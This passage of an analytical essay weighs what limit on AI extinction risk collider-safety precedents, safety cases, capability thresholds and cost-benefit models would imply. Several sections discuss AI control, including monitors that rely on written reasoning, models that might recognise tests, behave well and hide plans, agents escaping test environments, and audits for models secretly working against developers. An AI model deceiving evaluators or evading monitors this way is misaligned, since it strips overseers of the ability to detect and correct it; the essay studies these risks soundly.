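| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
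| Eliezer Yudkowsky, decision theorist | Over 95% | "Doom", no period given | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

Few of these numbers measure the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, at a 46% chance of doom, while AI Impacts puts his estimate for extinction at 10–20%. The gap presumably reflects different definitions. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

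The people who speak out are not a random sample either. Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that acknowledges recruiting through its own contacts and overrepresenting safety staff. In an extreme case of selection, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the talks began. Asking AI systems doesn't avoid the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found a median of 10% among 241 models, but these probably learned the figure from human writing.

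Axios suggests that a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That is a good reason to distrust the exact number, but not to treat the risk as negligible. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19% has an overall estimate of 10%. The collider reviews did not involve uncertainty on that scale, and the debate there was about whether an upper bound of one in 50 million was good enough.

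### The false-alarm argument

A sceptic might expect fears about AI to come to nothing, as the fears about colliders did. In both cases, people described a disaster that nobody had ever seen, and alarming headlines followed. The sceptic sees AI as the latest of many technologies that were supposed to end the world.

That list does count for something, since each feared technology that humanity survives is some evidence that such fears are exaggerated. Freitas-Groff tried to work out how much. He counted past inventions that could have seemed to threaten extinction, and started from a standard assumption about the chance that such an invention is fatal, called a Beta(½, ½) distribution. If *n* inventions have passed without an extinction, the estimated chance that the next one is fatal is

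1 ÷ (2*n* + 2).

Grouping the inventions into broad categories gave him an estimate of 5%, which corresponds to nine categories. Other ways of counting gave between about 0.6% and 6%. Humanity would need to survive roughly 500,000 such inventions before the estimate fell to one in a million.

The sceptic can object that, with no record at all, the formula gives a new invention a 50% chance of ending humanity, which is absurd for most inventions. But someone who starts from a much lower number is relying on a prior judgement that the technology is safe, and the false alarms add little support for that judgement.

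Freitas-Groff's most reassuring calculation uses a different reference class, made up of dangers that people have argued could cause human extinction and whose probability someone has estimated from at least some data. It includes asteroids, exploding stars, biological weapons, nuclear war, climate change and natural vacuum decay, but no collider scares. The weighted mean is 1.08 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Over fifty years this comes to

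1.08 × 10⁻⁶ × 50 ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 0.005%. The highest estimate in the class is 0.056%.

The average is less reliable than it looks. If all 16 entries had equal weight, the one for biological terrorism would supply about 60% of the total. That entry is an extrapolation to 8 billion deaths from a statistical pattern in the deaths from smaller attacks. At least one other entry seems to be a mistake. The yearly rate for a 10-kilometre asteroid is nearly 70 times the one Kent cited and looks like a figure for a whole century, but correcting it would barely change the average.

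Adding colliders would lower the average, as would adding any other fear that proved groundless. With equal weights, 16 more dangers of almost zero probability would halve it. The average therefore depends on how many implausible dangers one chooses to list, and it is very little help in judging whether AI belongs with those or with biological weapons.

Freitas-Groff thought this class probably gave too low a figure for AI, because AGI could pursue goals and most of the listed dangers could not. He also warned that the selection effect Tegmark and Bostrom described may make natural risks a poor guide to new man-made ones. But he allowed that AI might deserve a lower figure because the evidence for the danger is more speculative. He put more weight on his class of newly capable species, which gave a mean of 6.7% over fifty years, more than a thousand times higher. Across all his classes, the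 reasonable starting estimates for extinction by 2070 ran from one in 10,000 to one in 6.

Critics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis", in which each side responds with a class that suits its view. Freitas-Groff replied that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. He described his own work as rough and intended it as a starting point.

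A better answer to the sceptic is that physicists had reasons to think the colliders were safe before anyone switched them on. If a biopsy shows that one patient's lump is harmless, a second patient with a lump still needs a biopsy. The collider reviews served as the biopsy, however imperfectly, and AI has not yet had an equivalent. The sceptic needs a similarly strong argument that advanced AI cannot cause extinction, or is extremely unlikely to.

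In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), the philosopher Leben distinguished the two cases by asking whether each danger is plausible enough to weigh at all. He thought that the LHC's black holes might fail this test and that AI could pass it. He noted that physicists largely dismissed the black holes, while several research groups have spent millions of dollars studying AI risk. That spending and attention don't show that the danger is real, but a fear that specialists still take seriously after examining it is better supported than one raised in a lawsuit by outsiders.

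### Other precedents

AI has other possible precedents besides colliders. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) uses the first atomic test and messages sent to extraterrestrials as historical precedents for AI. The AI Impacts list adds recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms.

| Case | Could theory rule out the danger? | Would smaller harms come first? | Who could stop it? |
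|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Largely | No | One wartime government |
| Colliders | Largely | No | The laboratories and their governments |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Probably, as local infections | Biologists and their funders |
| Messages to extraterrestrials | No | No | Nobody with clear authority |
| AI | No | Yes, so far | Several companies and governments |

The question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere is the closest match to the colliders, because physicists could settle it by calculation. Baum counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since the first one, none of which ignited the air. Both cases have the same weakness as precedents for AI, since nobody can calculate its risk this way.

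Biologists in the 1970s were in a position much more like that of AI researchers. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but other biologists persuaded him not to in case the bacteria escaped. In 1974 a committee he chaired asked for a moratorium on certain experiments, and biologists observed it even though many disagreed with it. The following year a conference at Asilomar, California, allowed most of the research to resume under strict guidelines and ruled out the most dangerous experiments. Over the next few decades, regulators relaxed many of the rules as the work proved mostly safe.

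Berg later said the committee had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be careful because it had no data. Sceptics can count the case as another false alarm, but it ended well partly because biologists tested the danger under controlled conditions instead of assuming there was none. The case differs importantly from AI because the committee privately believed there was little or no risk, according to Berg, and because engineered bacteria could not try to mislead the people studying them.

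Messages to extraterrestrials resemble AI in a different way, because the danger would come from another intelligence with its own aims. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message towards a star cluster 25,000 light years away, so a reply could not arrive for about 50,000 years. Nobody knows whether such messages are safe. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that a broadly representative international body should decide whether to send them, but the academy never adopted it. In 2015 a group of 28 scientists and business leaders called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more.

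Baum helped to assess one of these projects, with funding from the company behind it. The study found no significant risk because the transmitter was no stronger than the radio and television signals that already leak into space. Like the cosmic-ray argument, this shows that the new activity adds nothing that hasn't already happened harmlessly. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a model no more capable than those already in use. But developers usually aim to build more capable models, and the argument doesn't apply to those.

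Baum expected AGI to bring a much higher probability of catastrophe than his historical cases, although he acknowledged that this was debatable for messages to extraterrestrials. AI Impacts found that in all three cases where experts disagreed about the risk (recombinant DNA, messages to extraterrestrials and AI), some experts asked for a moratorium, but only the biologists got one.

### Estimating a risk and setting a limit

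Colliders are the wrong reference class for estimating the risk from AI, because they do not share the causes that would make an AI disaster likely or unlikely. They are more relevant to setting a limit on acceptable risk, because the people at risk would care less about how a disaster worked than about how many people could die, whether anyone had asked them, whether the harm could be undone and what they stood to gain. AI and colliders are alike in all of these respects except the potential benefits, which are much larger for AI and might justify a higher limit.

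Most of the other differences affect how large the risk is or how well anyone can measure it. If an AI system can hide its faults, for example, its developer will find it harder to show that the risk is below the limit, but that doesn't justify raising the limit. A regulator who relaxed the standard whenever the evidence was poor would reward developers for not understanding their own systems.

The harms being compared must also match. A limit taken from colliders applies to extinction, while the AI Impacts surveys also count permanent disempowerment, so comparing their median answer of 10% directly with Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ would overstate the gap by an unknown amount. Even if extinction made up only a hundredth of that 10%, its probability would still be one in a thousand.

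It is just as easy to mistake an estimate for a limit. Freitas-Groff's 0.005% is an average of the possible harm from various dangers, and nobody chose it as an acceptable level of risk for a new technology.

Recombinant DNA research resembles AI more closely than colliders do, but the biologists never stated a maximum probability of disaster and could not have calculated whether they were below one. They left a procedure of stopping the most worrying experiments, agreeing on precautions and relaxing them as evidence of safety accumulates. The older numerical limits, Compton's reported figure and Kent's proposals, come from the physics cases.

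## What limit on AI extinction risk would the collider precedents set?

The physics cases give six numerical standards for extinction risk, from Compton's reported three in a million down to Kent's 10⁻²² per year. Even the most lenient of these is about 30,000 times lower than the 10% chance of extinction, or something as bad, that the median AI researcher gave in the latest survey. But nobody knows how to show that an advanced AI system meets any of these standards, so requiring developers to meet one would amount to a ban.

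### Six standards side by side

The table applies each standard to today's population of 8 billion and compares it with an illustrative AI extinction risk of 1% a year. That risk adds up to almost 10% over ten years, which is close to Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade. The last column uses the ten-year total wherever a standard covers a whole project.

| Standard | Period | Highest probability | Expected deaths allowed | How many times higher the AI risk would be |
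|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit | Whole project | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| The Dar paper's bound | Whole project (ten years) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 160 | 5 million |
| One expected death | Whole project | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 800 million |
| Asteroid test | Per year | 10⁻⁹ | 8 a year | 10 million |
| Kent's limit for people now alive | Per year | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000008 a year | 10¹³ |
| Kent's limit with future lives | Per year | 10⁻²² | 0.00001 a year, out of 10¹⁷ future lives | 10²⁰ |

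Compton's figure, the asteroid test and Kent's two figures are limits that someone proposed or reportedly set. The Dar figure is only an upper bound that physicists called safe. Compton's limit had no time period, so it could also be compared with one year of AI development instead of ten, which would make the gap a factor of about 3,000. In 1945 his limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. The population has more than tripled since then, so the same limit now allows more than three times as many. Keeping expected deaths at 7,000 today would require a limit of about one in a million.

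The gaps are so wide that the exact AI estimate hardly matters. A risk 10,000 times lower, at one in a million a year, would still add up to three times Compton's limit over ten years. Yann LeCun's estimate of under 0.01%, among the lowest from any prominent researcher, would still allow a risk 30 times Compton's limit.

Survey answers are guesses, so they can't prove that AI exceeds a limit. Kent's approach doesn't require that proof, because the people who want to go ahead must show that the risk is low enough.

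### How far a safety case could lower the risk

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power usually show this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Somebody must choose a risk tolerance before anyone can argue that a system is "acceptably" safe.

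Suppose an AI company's safety case puts the extinction risk from its next model at 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that the case has a 1% chance of being unsound, and that the chance of disaster is 1% if it is. By the argument-failure formula, the total risk is

10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁴.

That risk is 100,000 times the company's figure and about 30 times Compton's limit. Further work that cut the company's figure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵ would make no practical difference, because almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong.

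A 1% chance of disaster if the safety case is unsound may also be too low for AI. A physicist could defend a small figure for the LHC because a disaster there required extra dimensions of a suitable size. But someone who put the risk from AI at 10% before reading the safety case should presumably return to 10% on learning that it was worthless. If the case has a 1% chance of being unsound, it can reduce her estimate by a factor of 100 at most, to 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. For her estimate to fall to Compton's limit, the chance that the case was unsound would have to be below about one in 33,000.

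The correction matters much less for an argument that the risk is 10%. If that argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, the total risk is between 9.9% (if disaster is impossible when the argument fails) and 10.9% (if disaster is then certain). An overall judgement of 10% should already include such doubts. Ord and colleagues note that for very high estimates, doubt about the argument lowers the probability of disaster. Argument failure is therefore mainly a problem for claims that AI is extremely safe, and it is not a reason to dismiss a moderately high estimate.

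Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to work out how confident anyone could be in such an argument. They studied a much smaller danger than extinction, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Their example was an "inability" case, which argues that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do the harm. They took a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in every component, since

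0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

They expected this to be very hard to justify, especially for judgements about future events, and harder still for a complete safety case. By the same arithmetic, to get the chance of a flaw down to one in 33,000, each of the seven components could have only about a four in a million chance of being wrong. Barrett and colleagues left open whether there is a realistic way to reach the confidence that catastrophic harms require.

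They also tried replacing a panel of human experts with language models, which estimated the probability that each component was true. Other people can repeat that procedure exactly, but similar models may all make the same mistake. The estimates still helped identify the weakest parts of the argument, even if nobody should trust the final percentage.

AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases despite these difficulties. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could easily be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of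 AI capability.

### Limits proposed for AI

Few people have said how much extinction risk from AI they would accept. The philosopher Huw Price proposed a limit based on commercial aviation. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price assumed about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He offered one in ten million as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

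This comparison is difficult because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. Suppose a serious accident kills 150 people. At Price's rate, each flight then carries 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ expected deaths, and an AI project with the same number would need an extinction risk of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Across all flights, though, about 450 people would die each year, and matching that total would allow an AI extinction risk of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ a year. Comparing AI with all flights rather than one therefore raises the limit 30 million times, even though the safety record is the same. Price's figure matches neither limit when applied directly to one AI project, where it would allow 800 expected deaths.

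Engineering standards raise the same problem. American guidance for airliners sets a limit of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure. This is much less strict than the asteroid test, whose similar figure is per year, because an aircraft that flew all year would have nearly a one in 100,000 chance of such a failure. Designers of American highway bridges work to about a 0.02% chance of failure over 75 years. These figures are for accidents that might kill hundreds of people, so they would be very lenient limits for one that killed everybody. They do show what engineers consider intolerable. In 1978, workers quickly reinforced New York's Citicorp Center after an engineer estimated that it had about a one in 16 chance of collapsing each year.

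The most permissive limit comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. According to AI Impacts, he wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2% if the reward was learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. A 2% risk would mean 160 million expected deaths among people now alive. His limit is 200,000 times Price's and nearly 7,000 times Compton's, but the cumulative risk from AI would exceed it in just over two years if the annual risk were 1%. Aaronson was describing the risk he might personally accept for that reward, and he did not offer it as a rule for regulators.

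Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the reply to the collider reviewers about survival as evidence, has asked AI companies for an estimate of the risk rather than a limit on it. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he urged them to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. His own estimate was 90%, based on work with three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how well people and weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones. He argued that companies needed to do more than say they felt good about their systems. He thought that if several companies reached similar figures, governments would find the political will to agree on global safety rules.

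Compton is an odd person to name this after, because no one can trace a calculated probability of disaster to his colleagues. A Compton constant would measure the probability of losing control of an AI, which need not lead to extinction, so a regulator could not compare it directly with the limits in the table. Still, publishing the figure would make it harder for a company to treat a risk as acceptable without saying how large it was. Readers could also examine the assumptions behind the figure, and someone other than the company could choose the limit.

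### When a limit becomes a ban

Suppose a government required developers to show that each new model met Compton's limit of three in a million, the most lenient of the six standards. By the same statistics as for the inspector's bolts, showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about a million harmless releases of comparable models. There have been no natural trials of AI, and no tested theory makes up for their absence. Nobody yet knows how to make a safety case nearly reliable enough, so no developer could comply and the limit would in effect ban new models.

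A limit of 10⁻²² would ban the same models. The six standards differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, but this makes no practical difference for advanced AI until someone can justify a claim that the risk is as low as about one in a million. Choosing between Compton's limit and Kent's is therefore much less urgent than deciding what to do when nobody can meet either.

One answer is to accept the ban. Kent argued that it is indefensible to assume every interesting experiment must go ahead and to treat each risk analysis as a way to justify it. Price similarly argues that if wrongly dismissing a danger could kill everyone, the people who want to dismiss it should need much stronger evidence than the people who raise it. Courts and hospitals also set the burden of proof by which mistake is worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is worse, while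 emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart-attack patients because missing a real one could be fatal.

In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company continued with smaller training runs. Much like the biologists' moratorium of 1974, this was a ban that could be lifted with enough evidence. However, OpenAI set the standard itself, decided what would satisfy it, and did not use a probability of extinction.

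A total ban would be harder to lift, because much of the evidence about AI comes from building and testing it. Letting developers continue with smaller systems partly solves this, but results from a small model may not apply to a larger one, particularly if new behaviour emerges with each increase in capability, as OpenAI expects. A ban can also disadvantage a company that observes it alone. OpenAI later complained that it had put itself behind competitors by pausing training without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

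### Would the limit forbid everything?

Critics may object that strict limits would rule out almost any activity. The philosophical version of this objection is "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal an enormous reward if he hands over his wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can always promise a reward so large that its expected value exceeds the value of the wallet. Someone who decides by multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes seems bound to give in. In the same way, anyone could stop a project by claiming that it had a tiny chance of destroying the world.

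Price calls this a reasonable point and says any practical reply must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI at present because the probabilities experts give are "very far from tiny".

His reply works against someone who dismisses the danger from AI as a mugging, because a risk of 1% a year means 80 million expected deaths a year among people now alive, without counting astronomical numbers of future people. The reply is less useful for defending a very strict limit. If developers somehow reduced the risk to 10⁻¹² a year, Kent's first limit would still forbid the system, although the expected deaths would be only 0.008 a year. Kent's second limit would forbid it because of the expected loss of 100,000 future lives. That argument does resemble the mugging, because it relies on multiplying a probability that hardly anyone could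 estimate by an enormous number of people who may never exist.

Price's principle is about when to take a danger seriously, which is a separate question from when to forbid an activity. Investigating a danger is usually a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the activity. A one in a billion chance of extinction might justify paying researchers to look into it, even if it did not justify stopping.

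As with the falling pencil, someone must therefore judge whether there is a plausible route to disaster before the limit applies. A spam filter has no such route, so its developer should not have to prove that it will not cause human extinction. A system that can break into other computers and deceive its testers may have one. A regulator needs a practical way to tell which systems are dangerous enough for the limit to cover.

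### A limit that someone can check

A limit on capability could serve this purpose, because what a system does is easier to measure than the chance that it will cause extinction. Road laws similarly limit speed, which the police can check, instead of the probability that a driver will kill someone.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits of this kind on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed each threshold. Society could raise the limits as safety methods improved. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman argued that people could lose control of even a system with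 the right aims if it became far more capable than they could understand.

They would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and a lower score means better prediction. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. For now, a regulator would struggle to enforce this limit, although better tests might solve that problem.

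The more basic weakness is that nobody knows what probability of extinction corresponds to a given score. Governments can set speed limits using records of how many people die at different speeds, but no such records exist for AI, so a capability limit might be far too strict or far too loose. The proposal says society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but it leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

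Barrett and colleagues describe another approach, used for aircraft software and car electronics, in which engineers can follow a standard that specifies how much checking a given level of risk requires. Compliance is then indirect evidence about the probability of an accident. Frontier AI has no comparable standard, so developers have to decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

A developer can also make a weaker claim that is easier to support. For example, it could claim that the chance of a cyberattack causing more than a stated number of deaths is below a stated percentage, rather than that its model poses no cyber risk. Records of smaller incidents could then be evidence for or against the claim. A developer could also claim an upper limit on how often AI agents escape from their test environments, since evaluators can count escapes. That would still not set a limit on extinction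 risk, because no one knows how many escapes, if any, would lead to a catastrophe.

### Several layers of evidence

Another way to meet a strict limit is to combine independent safeguards. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in the autumn of 2026 and complained that it moved from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes him calling for "layers of redundancy" so that an occasional human error would not lead to disaster.

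OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now works this way, with four layers of protection, and that it learned from the July attack on Hugging Face not to rely on isolated test environments alone. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's aims, it depends more on isolation and monitoring. It cuts frontier training off from the live internet and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out.

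If four layers each had a one in 100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all four failing would be one in 100 million. That would meet Compton's limit for a single project, but the calculation applies only if any one layer would be enough on its own. In the fragment that Barrett and colleagues studied, every component had to hold, so each new component added another way for the argument to fail. Four such components, each with a one in 100 chance of error, would leave about a 4% chance that the conclusion was unsupported.

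It is also doubtful that the layers are independent for AI. OpenAI explains that monitoring works best when a model states its intentions in its written reasoning. Robinson worried that the latest models might recognise a test, behave well during it and act differently afterwards. A model that did this and left its plans out of its written reasoning could get past both the safety tests and the monitors, so two layers would fail for the same reason. Some of the collider arguments could also have failed together, but the physics did not change in response to the physicists' checks.

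Outside assessors might catch some of these shared failures. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models and safeguards, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether difficult tests bring it out, whether models have tried it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Evidence about training is especially valuable because it does not depend on observing the model misbehave, while the other three checks could all miss a model that hid its intentions well enough.

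The assessors are more independent than Brookhaven's reviewers, who wanted the results of the experiments they were judging. But the assessors still depend on OpenAI for access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that their access fell short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

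### Deciding without a number

If nobody can justify the probabilities, it may be better not to use them, because a poorly supported number can make people less careful. Price recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the space shuttle, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

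Many AI companies already have policies that rely on procedures more than on a stated probability of disaster. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies, all of which aim to keep risks at an acceptable level. A policy can require the company to stop if its safeguards are inadequate for a model's capabilities.

OpenAI's September guidelines for training go further, 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must write a dissent report, identifying flaws in the case and assessing the risk separately. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Training also stops automatically if staff do not respond in time to a high-priority safety alert. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*,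 Thezvi was not sure these measures would be enough but thought that carrying them out fully would be a very large improvement on current practice.

The dissent report is close to the red team that Calogero proposed for colliders, and no one has to pretend they can calculate a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. But the people with a veto still have to decide how much risk is too much. One might stop a run at a 1% chance of catastrophe and another at one in a million, and outsiders would not know which standard had prevailed, which was also Kent's complaint about the colliders.

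Price's account of the *Challenger* disaster shows why it also matters who holds the veto. The day before the launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Thiokol's managers recommended a delay but gave way when NASA objected. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. Under OpenAI's guidelines, an engineer in Boisjoly's position could write the dissent report, but only a senior leader could stop the run. If the company had published a limit in advance, the engineer could at least ask those leaders to show that the run was within it.

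## Do AI's expected benefits justify a higher limit?

The physics limits don't account for what people gain by taking the risk. If AI could cure most diseases and make everyone rich, people might reasonably accept more risk from it than from a collider built to study quark-gluon plasma. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much extinction risk such benefits would justify. Their answers range from almost zero to 97%, depending on whose lives they count and whether they include the option of waiting.

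### Weighing the colliders' benefits

Kent accepted only part of the complaint that he had ignored the benefits of research. He pointed out that his comparison with 120 certain deaths already accounts for those benefits, because people who would refuse to run RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people would do so despite everything physicists hoped to learn from it.

This reply doesn't cover his limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year, which he took from rules on radioactive waste. He granted that a full cost-benefit analysis might show that limit to be too strict, but insisted that benefits can only make a risk worth taking, never negligible. The difference matters because people who are told a risk is worthwhile can ask what they would get in return, while those told it is negligible have nothing to decide. RHIC's defenders had argued only that the machine was safe.

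Richard Posner, the judge who doubted the collider bounds, did weigh the benefits in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, explains that Posner wanted to use one simple cost-benefit framework for asteroids, accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. In the calculation that The Harvard Crimson describes, RHIC has a one in 10 million chance of killing 6 billion people within a decade:

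10⁻⁷ × 6 × 10⁹ = 600 expected deaths, or 60 a year.

At $5 million per life, one of the values Johnson considered, 60 expected deaths a year amount to a cost of $300 million. RHIC's discoveries would have to be worth more than that plus the cost of running it. But Posner also cited the most pessimistic bound from the Dar paper, one in 5 million per year, which allows 1,200 expected deaths a year, at a cost of $6 billion. Whether RHIC's benefits justify its risk could easily depend on which probability one uses, and neither is a measured risk.

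The Crimson's writer asked Harvard's experimental particle physicists whether Posner's calculations were correct, and they all said no. One of them, Gary Feldman, replied that risk-benefit analysis is "only useful if the risk is non-zero". But treating the risk as exactly zero ignores the chance that the argument for safety is flawed.

Kapusta was more sympathetic. He called Posner's perspective legitimate, though different from most scientists', and praised his idea of training more lawyers to be comfortable with science. Posner also wanted Congress to consider creating a federal board to review research in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid any project that posed an "undue risk to human survival".

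### How much risk is wealth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied a similar comparison to AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs faster economic growth against a chance of extinction. He measures how good a year of life is with the utility function

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ ÷ (1 − γ),

where *c* is a person's yearly consumption and γ is risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant *ū* makes being alive better than that. When γ is 1, the logarithm of *c* replaces the second term.

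Jones sets *ū* using the value Americans place on a year of life, which is about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, the function becomes *u* = 7 − 1/*c*. A year of life today is then worth 6, and no amount of wealth can make it worth more than 7.

Suppose that switching on an advanced AI carries a single, immediate extinction risk δ. Let *U* be the total utility of everyone alive now and in the future, with later years counting for less. Society should go ahead if

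*U*(without AI) < (1 − δ) × *U*(with AI).

The cut-off is the value of δ that makes the two sides equal. Jones works it out for an extreme case in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once but does not lengthen their lives:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)*v*) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)*g*/*d*).

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, 6. Without AI, consumption grows at *g* = 2% a year, and the future loses value at *d* = 2% a year. For two degrees of risk aversion, the cut-offs are

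γ = 2: 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or about 7.1%

γ = 3: 1/13 × 1/3 = 1/39, or about 2.6%.

For γ = 2, the 1/7 is the gap between today's 6 and the ceiling of 7, divided by the ceiling. The 1/2 appears because ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway, after discounting later years. Even infinite wealth is therefore worth little to people who are already fairly comfortable.

At γ = 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones found that conclusion unappealing, and economists usually assume a higher γ. The result is very sensitive to γ, which describes people's preferences, not AI.

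Jones also considers a risk that accumulates each year while AI raises consumption by 10% annually. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the annual risk multiplied by *v* does not exceed the growth rate. At a risk of 1% a year, people should stop once *v* has risen from 6 to 10. With γ = 1, that takes 40 years, and the total extinction risk reaches 33%. With γ = 2, *v* rises much faster as people get richer, so they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. At a risk of 2% a year, they should never start, because 2% × 6 is 12%, which exceeds the growth rate. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

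### Why longer lives raise the cut-off

Jones's cut-offs rise sharply if AI also lowers the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth, same lifespans | Infinite wealth, same lifespans | 10% growth, doubled lifespans | Infinite wealth, doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
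| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Someone who is already rich gains little from more money, but an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year. Halving the death rate cuts the rate at which the future loses value from 2% to 1.5% a year. If every year of life were equally good, people could accept a 25% risk of extinction in exchange for this and be no worse off, since 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%. The lower death rate accounts for nearly all of the cut-off at γ = 2 or 3.

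The median AI researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is above the cut-off for infinite wealth at γ = 2 and below the one for doubled lifespans. A decision to go ahead at that level of risk would therefore depend on the medical gains and how likely they are. If a safe AI had only a one in ten chance of bringing both infinite wealth and doubled lifespans, and life otherwise went on as before, the 30.4% cut-off would fall to about 4%.

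Even 4% is more than 10,000 times Compton's reported limit. Part of the gap comes from Jones's use of a price for a year of life based on the everyday risks people accept. That price may not apply to a chance of several per cent that everyone dies. Posner noted that most people would ask for a fortune to play Russian roulette but nothing to accept a minuscule risk.

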